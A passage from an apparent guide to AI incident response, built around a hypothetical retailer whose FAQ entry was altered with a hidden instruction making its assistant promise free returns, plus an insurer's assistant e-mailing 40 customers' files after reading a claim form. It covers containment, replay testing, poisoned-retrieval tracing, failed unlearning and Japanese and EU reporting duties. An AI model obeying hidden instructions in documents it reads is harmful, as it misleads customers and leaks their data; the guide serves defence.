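| People affected | None | 1 to 10 | 11 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
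| Actions taken | Displayed text only | Sent a message or file | Changed records | Moved money, deleted data or entered another system |
| Reversibility | No lasting effect | Staff can undo it within a day | Staff can undo part of it | Nobody can undo it |

A total of 0 to 3 is minor, 4 to 6 moderate, 7 to 9 serious, and 10 to 12 very serious. If anyone who knows the method can repeat the fault at will, the team then raises the incident by one class until it has closed the route. A hidden instruction that works usually meets this test, but a lost laptop does not.

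Suppose the insurer's assistant shows one customer another customer's home address because two requests arrived at the same moment. The data is personal (2), one person is affected (1), the assistant only displayed text (0), and the disclosure is irreversible (3). The total is 6, which puts the incident in the moderate class. It stays in that class because nobody can cause the fault deliberately.

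Suppose the hidden instruction in the claim form worked, and the assistant e-mailed 40 customers' files, including medical details, to an outside address. The incident scores 3 points for the data, 2 for the people, 1 for sending the files and 3 because nobody can get them back. The total of 9 makes it serious, but it is rated very serious until the insurer blocks the route, because anyone can submit a claim form.

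Under the older approach based on confidentiality, integrity and availability, both cases would count as a loss of confidentiality. Both might also rate low on financial loss on the first day, before any claims or fines arrive. They differ in urgency mainly because of how sensitive the data is and whether the attacker can try again.

If the team doesn't yet know a fact, it should assume the worst plausible value and correct the score later. In the second case, the team would count every customer whose file the assistant could open, until it confirmed from the logs that the assistant had sent only 40.

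The scale underrates physical harm. A dangerous medical answer that injures one person gets only 4 points, 1 for affecting one person and 3 because the injury is irreversible. An organisation should therefore assign the highest class to any incident that threatens life or health, whatever its total.

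## Containing, investigating and recovering from an incident

The response begins once someone decides that an alarm is an incident. ISO/IEC 27035-1 defines incident response as the actions that mitigate or resolve an incident, including those that restore the normal operation of a system and the information stored in it. With an AI service, mitigating an incident is usually easier than resolving it, because a team can often stop the harm within minutes but may never find a defect it can repair.

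### Free returns for everyone

The Japan AI Safety Institute's hypothetical call centre, used earlier to illustrate observability and controllability, involves three companies. A developer built the language model, a provider fine-tuned it for call centres, and a retailer used it to answer customers from a database of frequently asked questions (FAQ). An attacker hid text in one FAQ entry that instructed the assistant to promise free returns to anyone whose question retrieved that entry.

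If the retailer is unprepared, the promise spreads on social media and customers return so many goods that the warehouse can't operate. The developer reports that its model is working normally, the provider sees nothing unusual in its fine-tuning logs, and nobody finds a trace of an overridden command.

The only time the institute gives is 2 p.m., and it gives no quantities. The rest of this timeline and all other figures for the retailer below are hypothetical.

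| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11:40 | The attacker uses a stolen editor's account to change the FAQ entry on returns |
| 14:00 | The search index updates, and the assistant starts to promise free returns |
| 17:30 | The first complaint arrives, from a customer whose courier demanded payment |
| 18:00 | The person on duty sends all questions about returns to human staff |
| 18:20 | Staff withdraw the altered entry and restore Friday's version |
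| Tuesday and Wednesday | The three companies investigate and test |
| Thursday | The assistant answers questions about returns again |

A stranger changed stored information and disrupted the warehouse, so this is a security incident under the Japanese definition. In a ministry, it would also be a risk case because customers relied on false information.

### Deciding what to stop

At 18:00 the person on duty doesn't know whether the fault lies in the FAQ, the model or something else. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Every AI system should therefore have a short-term containment plan, written before launch, for what to do with it in the meantime. Microsoft similarly advises, in a blog post on incident response for AI, stopping the harm first and investigating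 in parallel.

The assistant handles 1,000 conversations an hour, of which about 30 bring up the returns entry. One employee can answer about 60 questions in an eight-hour day.

| Measure | Does it stop the false promise? | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the assistant | Yes | About 133 extra staff, or 1,000 unanswered conversations an hour | Customers with unrelated questions lose help too |
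| Send returns questions to people | Mostly | Four staff | The software that sorts questions misses some |
| Withdraw the FAQ entry | Yes, if no copies remain | A few minutes' work | The model makes up a returns policy |
| Disable the tool that issues prepaid labels | No, but it limits the loss | Customers with faulty goods wait for a label | The promise keeps spreading |
| Block the phrase "free returns" in answers | In part | Very little | The filter misses "you won't pay postage" and blocks true statements about faulty goods |
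| Change the model | Perhaps not | Hours of testing | The new model reads the same entry and obeys it |

Sending returns questions to people is the best first step because it works whatever the cause turns out to be, and the retailer can find four people at short notice. Once somebody has seen the entry in the log, the retailer should withdraw it and restore the last good version at the same time. Without a returns policy to use, the model may write a plausible one, such as free returns, which many shops offer. The institute's well-prepared retailer does much the same by switching to a backup FAQ.

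Changing the model would be a poor choice here, although it makes sense when a fault begins right after a model update.

In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) says that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. Saul leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. The slides describe cases in which stopping an agent corrupted the systems that depended on it, rolling back to an older model broke other services, and isolating the search database took the whole service offline. Saul recommends listing the containment options for each component in advance, along with the business impact of each option and who may accept it.

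The right measure also depends on how the service works. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, suggests different measures for different designs:

- **Simple chatbot:** check inputs more strictly, filter content and lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.
- **Chatbot with memory:** reset the memory and isolate sessions.
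- **Retrieval-augmented generation:** quarantine the data source and check what the search returns.
- **Agent:** disable tools and tighten permissions.

Lowering the temperature can make the problem worse. If the hidden instruction has made "returns are free" the most probable answer, the assistant will give that answer more consistently at a lower temperature.

Microsoft responds to an incident in three stages. In the first hour, its responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for patterns and extend these measures to thousands of related items, mostly through automation. They fix the source last, which may take much longer. For the retailer, the second stage would mean searching the rest of the FAQ on Monday evening for other hidden instructions.

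Brennen adds that the response policy should cover when to watch an attacker and when to cut them off. The retailer can hardly let the assistant keep making promises just so it can learn more about the attacker, but it can remove the stolen account's rights and record who tries to use it.

### Finding the affected conversations

Between 14:00 and 18:00 the assistant held 4,000 conversations, and 3% of them, or 120, retrieved the altered entry. If the provider logged what each search returned, staff need to review only those 120 conversations. Without that log, they have to review all 4,000. At five minutes per conversation, the review takes 10 hours with the log and about 333 hours without it.

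A keyword search would shorten the longer job but would miss paraphrases. Staff could also read a random sample. If 9 out of 300 conversations contained the promise, the total number containing it would probably be between about 55 and 225. That helps the retailer estimate its costs, but it doesn't identify the customers who received the promise.

The 120 conversations that retrieved the entry are only a starting point for finding who received the promise. Staff might find it in only 96 of them, because the model did not follow the instruction in the other 24. Some customers may also have received it in conversations that never retrieved the entry, for example if the service reused a stored answer or saved the false policy in its memory. The provider should search the stored answers and the memory separately.

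The review has to start from the index update at 14:00. If staff went back only to the first complaint at 17:30, they would examine about 500 conversations and miss most of the affected customers. They also won't find people in the conversation logs who saw the promise on social media and sent their goods back.

### Preserving evidence that may change

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft advises containing first. These recommendations conflict only when a containment measure destroys evidence. If staff exclude the altered entry from the search without deleting it, they can copy it afterwards. But resetting the assistant's memory or purging conversation histories, both of which CoSAI lists as containment measures, would destroy any evidence not already copied.

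The retailer and its suppliers should secure these items, starting with those that may vanish soonest:

1. **The search index.** It may update again that night, so staff need a copy of its present state.
2. **The model version.** CoSAI suggests copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but only a company that holds the weights can do so. A customer of a hosted model can record the exact version, ask the developer to keep it available, and run its replay tests straight away in case the developer refuses.
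3. **The text the model received and its raw answers.** Nobody can recreate Monday's answers with certainty.
4. **Records at the provider and the developer.** Both should suspend routine deletion.
5. **The FAQ's version history and the editors' login records.** These connect the text to an account.

Staff should record who made each copy and when, and compute a hash of it so that others can later check that nobody has altered it.

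AI tools can help sort the records, but CoSAI warns that attackers may target those tools too. Like the automatic judge in AI-IRS, an assistant that summarises the retailer's evidence will read the hidden instruction, so it should run in isolation from other systems.

### Telling a poisoned source from a model error

In the institute's story, the developer and the provider may both be telling the truth. A model that follows text in its input is working normally, and fine-tuning logs can't contain an instruction that arrived after the fine-tuning. Each company checked its own part and found no fault, but the cause was in the retailer's FAQ.

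The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes three possible causes of such an answer: contaminated documents, a faulty outside service, and a model that makes things up. Staff can separate them by replaying the logged text of one affected conversation with a single change at a time. With 50 runs of each variant, the retailer might get these results:

| Text given to the same model version | Runs with the false promise |
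|---|---|
| Exactly as logged | 41 of 50 |
| Without the returns entry | 0 of 50 |
| With Friday's version of the entry | 0 of 50 |
| With the altered entry, minus the hidden instruction | 0 of 50 |

The last row matters because the attacker might also have changed other wording. After fifty clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is so far below 82% that the cause is clear.

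Other results would suggest different causes. If the promise also appeared with Friday's version, the model might be misreading a correct text, for example by dropping the condition from "returns of faulty goods are free". If it appeared with no returns entry, the provider should check the system prompt and the memory before concluding that the model is at fault. If it never reappeared, the developer might have changed the model, or software might have altered the answer on its way to the customer.

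An employee could have created a poisoned entry by mistake, for example by pasting in a draft promotion. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The sample predates today's chatbots, so the share may have changed, but it is still a good reason to check the version history before announcing an attack.

#### When there is more than one poisoned entry

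Suppose the search gives the model the five most relevant passages, and the attacker has planted eight versions of the false policy. If staff remove only the five they can see, the other three move into the top five and the model makes the same promise again.

*RAGForensics*, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), repeats the search and removes suspicious texts until no poisoned ones remain among the top results. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) also looks beyond the initial top results, widening the search to every text that could be responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer first to a passage and then to the characters within it that best explain the answer, without needing access to the model's inner workings.

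Without such tools, the retailer can still follow the basic method by hand, removing entries and searching again. It should repeat this for many questions, since RAGForensics works on one question at a time and the attacker may also have planted text about refunds or warranties.

#### Who does what

| Company | Evidence it holds | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer (user) | FAQ versions, editors' logins, complaints | Find out who changed the entry and how |
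| Provider | Search logs, text sent to the model, system prompt, fine-tuning records | Run the replays, list the affected conversations, check other customers' services |
| Developer | Exact model version, its own request records | Keep the version available, and say whether anything changed around 14:00 |

CoSAI divides responsibility between only two groups. Providers, which include model developers, are responsible for the model's robustness and the machines it runs on. Consumers, which include application developers, control prompts and context and detect incidents. The middle company in the institute's scenario buys a model from one company and sells a service to another, so it fits both descriptions. A contract based on this division would have to state which duties that company has.

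The final report may have to list several causes. Microsoft notes that AI failures can arise from a combination of factors, and that responders should not wait to isolate a single defect before acting. In this incident, the attacker had a stolen password, the FAQ software let one editor publish without approval, and the model followed instructions in its input. Preventing any one of these would probably have prevented the incident.

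### How many test runs are enough

On Tuesday another customer complains about being promised free returns. The log shows that the service did not retrieve the altered entry during this conversation, so the provider suspects that the model sometimes makes this mistake even without it.

If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

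n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An engineer who repeats a customer's question ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of answers, so ten answers without the fault are little reason to doubt the customer's complaint.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* notes that a team can verify a patch to ordinary software by replaying the failure. For a generative AI service, as in an audit of injection resistance, 299 clean runs after a repair show only, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1%. If the service receives 30 questions about returns an hour, a rate just under that limit would produce about seven false promises a day.

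Comparing results from before and after the repair is harder still. Suppose the fault appeared in 3 of 300 runs before the repair and in none of 300 afterwards. Even if the repair had done nothing, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that all three faults fell in the first batch. The team needs more runs, or a way to make the fault appear more often.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the service stores answers and reuses them, 299 runs of one question may amount to a single run. Testing 30 wordings ten times each better represents what customers will see, although it provides less evidence about any one wording.

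#### Why this fails against an attacker

A fault rate measured on typical questions is a fair guide to what customers will experience, because they don't choose their words to make the assistant fail. Attackers look for wording that does, and they change it after each failed attempt. A repair may block the original instruction every time but leave a reworded version working 40% of the time. The team can't detect this by repeating tests with the old wording, however many it runs.

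A low attack success rate doesn't offer much protection either. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. A repair that left a 0.5% success rate would still have about a 22% chance of passing the 299-run test.

Testing a control that the attacker's wording cannot affect is more useful. If the FAQ software now requires a second person to approve each change, checking the settings and confirming that one unapproved change is blocked is better evidence than hundreds of conversations with the assistant.

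### What eradication can mean

In conventional incident handling, eradication means removing the attacker's software and fixing the vulnerability that let it in. CoSAI groups the equivalent work for AI systems by where the problem lies. A team can remove poisoned data, return to a safe model version, change prompts and controls, or filter outputs.

Most of the retailer's work is cleaning up data. Staff delete the altered entry from the live FAQ, keeping the evidence copy elsewhere, and rebuild the search index. They also look for the false policy in stored answers and memory, and in every backup made after 11:40 on Monday, because restoring a backup from Monday night would bring the instruction back. Then they replace the stolen password and add the approval step.

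The model's tendency to follow instructions in documents remains. In the institute's story, the well-prepared retailer shares the details with the developer and the provider, who adjust the model's safety training and the filters around it. This may make similar attacks less likely to succeed, but the retailer cannot confirm by how much. Block lists help even less in the long run. Microsoft considers them necessary in the first hour but ineffective as a permanent solution, because adversaries adapt.

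The term "eradicated" can accurately describe the altered text and the attacker's access, but not the weakness itself. The incident file should state which problems staff removed and which they only made less likely, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk should sign it.

### When confidential data has entered training

A week later, the provider discovers that it used Monday's conversations to fine-tune the next version of the assistant. The conversations contain customers' names and addresses as well as the false returns policy. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter training data, and without such a record the provider might never have noticed.

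| Option | Does it remove the data? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the version from before the training | Yes, from the running service | The service loses other improvements, and the newer model still exists until someone deletes it |
| Retrain without the data | Yes, if no copy remains in the training set | Cost and time |
| Filter the answers | No | The filter misses paraphrases |
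| Unlearning | Doubtful | The data may return |

How much work retraining takes depends on when the data entered the model. Here it entered during fine-tuning, so the provider can go back to the developer's original model and repeat the fine-tuning without Monday's conversations, which is a fairly small job. If the data had entered during the developer's own training, the developer would have to rebuild the whole model, and it is unlikely to do that for one retailer's customers.

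Unlearning is meant to avoid this expense. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), it aims to make a trained model behave, on the chosen data, as if it had never seen that data, without damaging its other knowledge. Typical methods train the model further to suppress the unwanted answers.

Suppressing an answer does not necessarily remove the information from the model. TOFU, a common benchmark, treats unlearning as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the unlearned model and one trained without the data. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that passing this test shows forgetting only on the benchmark's own questions, and is little evidence of whether someone can get the information another way.

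Researchers have found several other ways:

- **Asking differently.** A model may pass the standard questions and still reveal the answer when someone rephrases them or asks it to play a role, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports.
- **Asking repeatedly.** *REBEL* (2026) cites research in which the information reappeared when the model answered many times with some randomness, although its single most probable answer looked safe. If an address appears in 1% of answers, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.
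- **Training a little more.** In the experiments in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), the "forgotten" information came back after a small number of training steps. The researchers could also reconstruct it from the model's internal calculations while the model's answers concealed it.
- **Compressing the model.** *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists earlier findings of the same kind, including one in which quantization restored the information. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

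The last two should worry the provider most because both are routine maintenance, so it could bring the addresses back by accident months after telling the retailer they were gone.

The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted the recovery of unlearned information through later training better than three older methods, though not as well as full retraining. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 publicly available unlearned models, made with eight methods, and found that a measure of the traces left inside a model predicts how much information later training will recover. However, when the researchers trained a model to lower that score directly, the score fell but later training recovered more information, because the knowledge was still in the model. A good score is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning if the provider trained the model to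 improve that score.

Some of these attacks require the model's weights, so unlearning protects a hosted model better than one that anyone can download. Unlearning is defensible as a temporary measure while the provider prepares a clean version. If the provider has promised to delete names and addresses, current evidence supports only retraining the model or returning to an earlier version.

### Tests before restart

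By Wednesday evening the retailer knows the cause and has a clean FAQ. Before the assistant answers returns questions again, the three companies could carry out these checks:

1. Search every live copy of the FAQ, the stored answers and the memory for the hidden instruction and for other text that addresses an AI.
2. Try to publish a change with one editor's account. The software must refuse.
3. Ask about returns in 30 different wordings, ten times each. No answer may promise free returns outside the real policy.
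4. Put a harmless instruction in a test entry, such as "mention a blue umbrella", and count how often the model obeys. It will probably obey sometimes. The result shows how much the retailer still depends on the approval step.
5. Rerun a saved set of questions on other subjects, in case the repair has damaged those answers.
6. Withdraw the test entry again and time how long it takes to disappear from the answers.

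CoSAI recommends restoring a service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at the main steps. Microsoft advises a period of monitoring after each stage of the repair, because a fix that passes one test may still fail under other conditions.

For a fault that staff can still put right, a full restart under close supervision is probably better than a small trial that takes days to show anything. The retailer needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of answers. Collecting them would take about 10 hours if the assistant handled all 30 returns questions an hour, but about 100 hours if it handled only 10% of them. During a full restart, three employees could read every answer within minutes and correct any mistake before the customer posts the goods. If the assistant could move money or delete records, the slower restart would be safer.

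### How the published playbooks compare

CoSAI's framework appeared a few months after the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. Both documents are free and adapt the usual stages of incident response to AI.

| Step | CoSAI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Depends on the design; quarantine the source in a service that searches documents | Quarantine suspicious sessions, limit queries, isolate exposed system prompts |
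| Evidence | Forensic copies before containment | Logs during detection; for supply-chain attacks, preserved files listed under post-incident work |
| Eradication | Remove poisoned data and rebuild the index | Clean the training data, verify model files, retrain if necessary |
| Outside providers | A general division of responsibility | Replace keys, suspend use, recheck outputs, request a report on the cause |
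| Restart | In phases, with closer monitoring | Full check of the model, including its resistance to injection |

CoSAI's framework is more useful for the free-returns incident. It includes a sample playbook for poisoned document searches, in which staff remove the suspicious item from the index, have a person review it, rebuild the index and log the event. CoSAI wrote it for a slightly different attack, in which someone adds misleading tags to push products up or down in the results. The sample has no step for finding people who already received a bad answer, so a retailer that followed it alone would clean the FAQ without identifying the 96 customers. CoSAI's general workflow does call for identifying affected users.

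CoSAI presents its sample playbooks in CACAO, a format that lets security software carry out a playbook step by step. But software that applies the format strictly might reject the playbook for poisoned searches, because it uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" type, neither of which appears in CoSAI's own summary of the format. A team can still use that playbook as a flow chart.

OWASP clearly describes the poisoning of document searches as a type of attack, but its containment and eradication lists focus on the model and its files and omit withdrawing a poisoned document. A retailer could verify the model's checksum, clean its training data and retrain it, and still have the altered entry in its FAQ. OWASP's chapter on outside model providers is better because it recommends reassessing every output from the period of the compromise. The 120 conversations need the same review,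 even though nobody had compromised the developer in this case.

Neither document's recovery steps specify how many test runs a team needs before calling a fault repaired, and neither relies on unlearning. Both documents suit a team that wants to check its existing procedure for gaps.

The US standards institute NIST plans further guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two workstreams, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction. The hidden FAQ instruction would fall under the first, but if the model had invented the same returns policy by itself, the incident would fall under the second. The retailer could not have known which kind of incident it had at 18:00 on Monday, so the two sets of guidance will need to share their first steps.

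## Notifying those affected and learning from the incident

The retailer should tell the 96 customers that returns are not free, since they may otherwise post goods back without expecting to pay. It probably has nothing to report to the privacy regulator, because the attacker altered a returns policy and took no personal data. A team often has to work out whom to tell before the investigation ends.

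### Reporting a leak of personal data in Japan

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires businesses to report some leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC). AI実用ラボ's *顧客データを誤送信・紛失したら* (2026), a guide for small businesses that draws on the PPC's guideline, lists four triggers:

1. The data includes sensitive information, such as someone's medical history.
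2. Misuse of the data could cause financial loss, as with card numbers or the login details for a payment service.
3. Someone may have acted against the business with a wrongful purpose, for example by breaking into its systems.
4. The leak affects more than 1,000 people.

Any one trigger is enough to require a report, and the first three apply regardless of how many people are affected. A possible leak also counts. The business must send a preliminary report within about three to five days of learning of the event, and a final report within 30 days, or 60 if the third trigger applies. In principle, it must also notify the people affected.

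A business does not have to report the incident if strong encryption or a similar measure protected the data. The encryption must make the data practically unreadable by the standards of the time, and the business must have kept the key safe. This exemption would cover data on an encrypted laptop, but it rarely applies when a model leaks information through its outputs, because those outputs are in plain text.

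When the insurer's assistant shows one customer's home address to another because of a timing error, none of the triggers applies, but the insurer should still tell the customer whose address was shown. The insurer has to report the leak of the 40 files that the assistant e-mailed to an attacker, because it meets the first and third triggers.

This law does not cover a false or biased answer that exposes no personal data, and Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI imposes no comparable reporting duty on companies. Under DS-920, however, ministries must report risk cases to the government's advisory board. According to デジタル社会推進会議幹事会, they also send the board an overview of their AI systems about once a quarter. The overview could show that several ministries depend on the same faulty service, though it is too infrequent to serve as a warning.

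### The 2026 amendments

Parliament amended the privacy law in July 2026. Some parts take effect on 17 January 2027, and the rest within two years of the law's promulgation on 17 July 2026 (渡邉, 2026, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*). The present reporting rules therefore still apply.

The PPC secretariat's *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026) describes the planned changes to reporting:

- A business could skip some preliminary reports if an accredited body or another third party has checked its procedures.
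- It could report misdirected data about a single person in periodic batches, instead of sending a final report each time.
- It could use a substitute for individual notice when the leaked data means nothing by itself, such as an internal customer number.
- It would have to report illegal transfers of personal data to third parties as well as leaks.

The PPC is still drafting the details. Both houses of parliament asked it to define the exception to individual notice precisely, so that businesses can't apply it too broadly. For an AI service, a leaked log of internal customer numbers might qualify for the exception, but the text of the conversations would not.

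An answer that shows one customer's details to another resembles a letter put in the wrong envelope, but the same software fault may produce hundreds of such answers. A business that waits to report them together under the batch rule should at least check whether they have a common cause.

The amendments introduce administrative fines. In *改正個人情報保護法に備える*, a guide for IT departments, Yoshida (2026) explains that the fines cover four kinds of misconduct, including illegal transfers to third parties, but not weak security that lets an attacker in.

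### Duties in the European Union

An insurer with customers in the EU may have to report the same event there. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

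The EU's AI Act also requires reports of "serious incidents". These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 places this duty mainly on providers of high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that sets health insurance premiums, but an assistant that only explains policies normally isn't on it.

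The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would postpone them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so providers should check the current text of the Act. Under a separate duty, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

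| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's privacy law, preliminary report | One of the four triggers | About 3 to 5 days | PPC, or the authority responsible for the industry |
| Japan's privacy law, final report | The same | 30 days, or 60 if someone acted with a wrongful purpose | The same |
| Japan's privacy law, individual notice | The same, unless notice is difficult | Promptly, depending on the situation | People affected |
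| DS-920, ministries only | Risk case | When it occurs and again after the response | Advisory board's secretariat |
| GDPR, report | Breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, individual notice | High risk | Without undue delay | People affected |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority |
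| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The deadlines in Article 73 are upper limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

### Whether entering data in an outside chatbot is a leak

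Suppose a claims handler pastes a customer's medical report into a free chatbot to get a summary. The PPC's current guideline defines a leak as data flowing outside the business, but excludes data that the business deliberately provides to a third party. The claims handler acted deliberately, but the insurer may have forbidden sharing the report this way.

As with the merger plan pasted into a chatbot, the answer depends largely on what the provider does with the text. デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 warns ministries that they may break the privacy law if a provider uses personal information in a prompt for anything other than generating a response. Officials have to confirm, for example, that the provider won't train a model on it. If the insurer has approved the service and the contract rules out other uses, entering the report is normally outsourced processing.

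If the provider may train on the text, the insurer could argue that it made a transfer, perhaps an illegal one, but had no leak to report. That argument is weak when the employee broke company rules, since the insurer itself never chose to provide the data. It would also produce an odd result, because the customer's medical history is equally exposed whether the event is called a transfer or a leak. The amendment will make illegal transfers reportable too, which will largely remove the incentive to argue about this.

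Until then, the insurer should treat unauthorised use of a chatbot as a possible leak and check the four triggers. The medical report meets the first, even though it concerns a single customer. A list of 30 names and addresses would probably meet none. In either case, the insurer should ask the provider to delete the text, and should keep the provider's reply.

### When the clock starts

On Monday a customer tells the insurer's call centre that the assistant described a stranger's cancer treatment. The call centre informs the security team on Wednesday. On Friday the provider replies that it can't tell whose data appeared.

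In Japan, the reporting period starts when any department learns of the event, so the insurer's began on Monday. AI実用ラボ advises recording who learned what and when, and marking missing facts as unconfirmed instead of guessing. The insurer can file a preliminary report that describes the answer, gives the number of people affected as unknown and explains how it is trying to find them.

Many businesses report unauthorised access without knowing how many people it affected. The PPC's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, and the number affected was unknown in 197 of them (24%).

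With generative AI, the stranger whose details appear in an answer may not exist. The insurer can search its records for those details, which should take an hour or so. If they match a customer, it has good reason to suspect a leak. If nothing matches, the model may have invented or memorised them, and the insurer should pass the answer on to the developer. It shouldn't wait for certainty before reporting, since the Japanese duty covers possible leaks. Under the GDPR, the 72 hours start when the insurer is reasonably certain that a breach occurred, and it can supply missing details later.

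If the insurer can't tell whose data leaked, it can start with everyone whose file the assistant opened during the period and narrow the list using the logs. If it still can't identify or contact those affected, it can publish an announcement and open a contact point. The announcement needs to include the dates and the type of data to be useful. Writing to all 200,000 customers about a leak that affected one of them would cause a great deal of needless worry.

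### Who reports when three companies hold the facts

In the Japan AI Safety Institute's hypothetical cases, the developer and the provider each report that their own part is working properly. These findings need not delay a privacy report, because the duty to report falls on the business that handles the personal data, whether or not it caused the leak.

The insurer has the duty to report incidents involving its customer files. A provider that processes the files on its behalf also has a duty under Japanese law, but can discharge it by notifying the insurer. The insurer's time limit for reporting then starts no later than when it receives the notice. Both companies may also report, which the PPC gives as one reason a single event can appear twice in its figures. A joint report is usually better because separate reports may give conflicting dates or numbers.

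If the model reproduces personal data from the developer's own training set, the developer has the stronger duty. Being abroad does not by itself exempt it. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that the law covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan while offering them goods or services.

Under the amendment, the PPC plans to exempt a processor from most duties if it only follows the client's instructions and the contract settles every aspect of how it handles the data. The processor would still have to keep the data secure and stay within the agreed task. The commission's example is a company that types in data as instructed. A provider that only runs a model on the insurer's text might qualify, but one that chooses what to retrieve or store probably makes too many decisions of its own.

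Under the AI Act, an organisation that finds a serious incident in a high-risk system it uses must inform the provider first and then the authority. The insurer should therefore settle in advance who files each report, and send its own on time even if the other companies haven't replied.

### Sharing what nobody has to report

An attacker who hides an instruction in a claim form sent to one insurer can send the same form to other insurers. The law doesn't require the first insurer to warn the others. The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes an early-warning network in which organisations would share AI vulnerabilities, warning signs and countermeasures. It argues that a weakness can spread with a model to everyone who uses it, so no single organisation sees the whole problem.

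The institute would combine the network with a common data format and response protocol. The protocol would set out what to stop, what to isolate and how to recover. Members would share only what is necessary, with different levels of access, and would have a procedure for correcting false alarms. This is still a proposal, and its success would depend on whether companies believe a warning won't be used against them.

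Sharing the exact wording of an injected instruction helps others search their documents for it, but also gives attackers a working example. If members feed the warning to AI tools, the quoted instruction might trigger the attack. The network should therefore restrict access to the full text, store it in a form that software doesn't pass to a model by default, and give members without access a description and the outside address that the attacker used.

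Japan already has some channels for reporting problems and sharing warnings. People who find a flaw in a software product can report it to IPA, and JPCERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates responses to security incidents, works with the developer to prepare and publish a fix. Ministries can also ask the Digital Agency's AI help desk for advice, and the agency circulates warnings at a regular meeting of chief AI officers. None of these is an obvious place for a private company to share a report of a biased answer or an agent's unexplained action.

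#### Whether an injection weakness should have a CVE number

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international system that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. EchoLeak received a CVE number, which shows that prompt injection flaws and flaws in hosted services can receive them.

The CVE number suited EchoLeak because Microsoft could identify a route through a particular product and close it. A number would be much less useful for language models' general tendency to follow text they read, which has no fixed version. A related catalogue, CWE, lists types of weakness instead of individual flaws, and its entry CWE-1427 covers failure to neutralise input used in prompts for language models.

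A reasonable test of whether a flaw suits a CVE entry is whether someone could later say that it is fixed. A link filter that misses certain addresses and a plug-in that runs commands from a web page both pass this test, but a model's tendency to sometimes obey hidden text does not. Comparing components with CVE entries, as AI-IRS proposes, will therefore miss most weaknesses in the model itself.

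### Changing more than the faulty part

The incident management process in ISO/IEC 27035-1 ends with learning lessons. For the claim form incident, that means reassessing the risk as well as blocking the sender. The insurer had scored the risk of a leak at 4 and accepted it, assuming that a failure would expose one customer. If a connected assistant then sends out 40 files, that assumption was wrong. Raising the consequence from 2 to 3 brings the score to 6, which is above the insurer's limit, so the insurer has to reduce the risk again or withdraw the feature.

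The review should end with specific changes and evidence that somebody made them:

| Finding | What to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant could open other customers' files while reading a claim form | Risk score and access rights | A test account fails to open a second customer's file |
| It could write to any address | List of permitted destinations | The log shows a blocked test message |
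| The call centre waited two days to tell the security team | Reporting rule and staff training | The next rehearsal takes less than an hour |
| The provider took three days to supply its search records | Contract deadline and export format | The provider delivers sample records on time |
| No test had used a hidden instruction in a form | Tests before each release | The new test fails on the old version |

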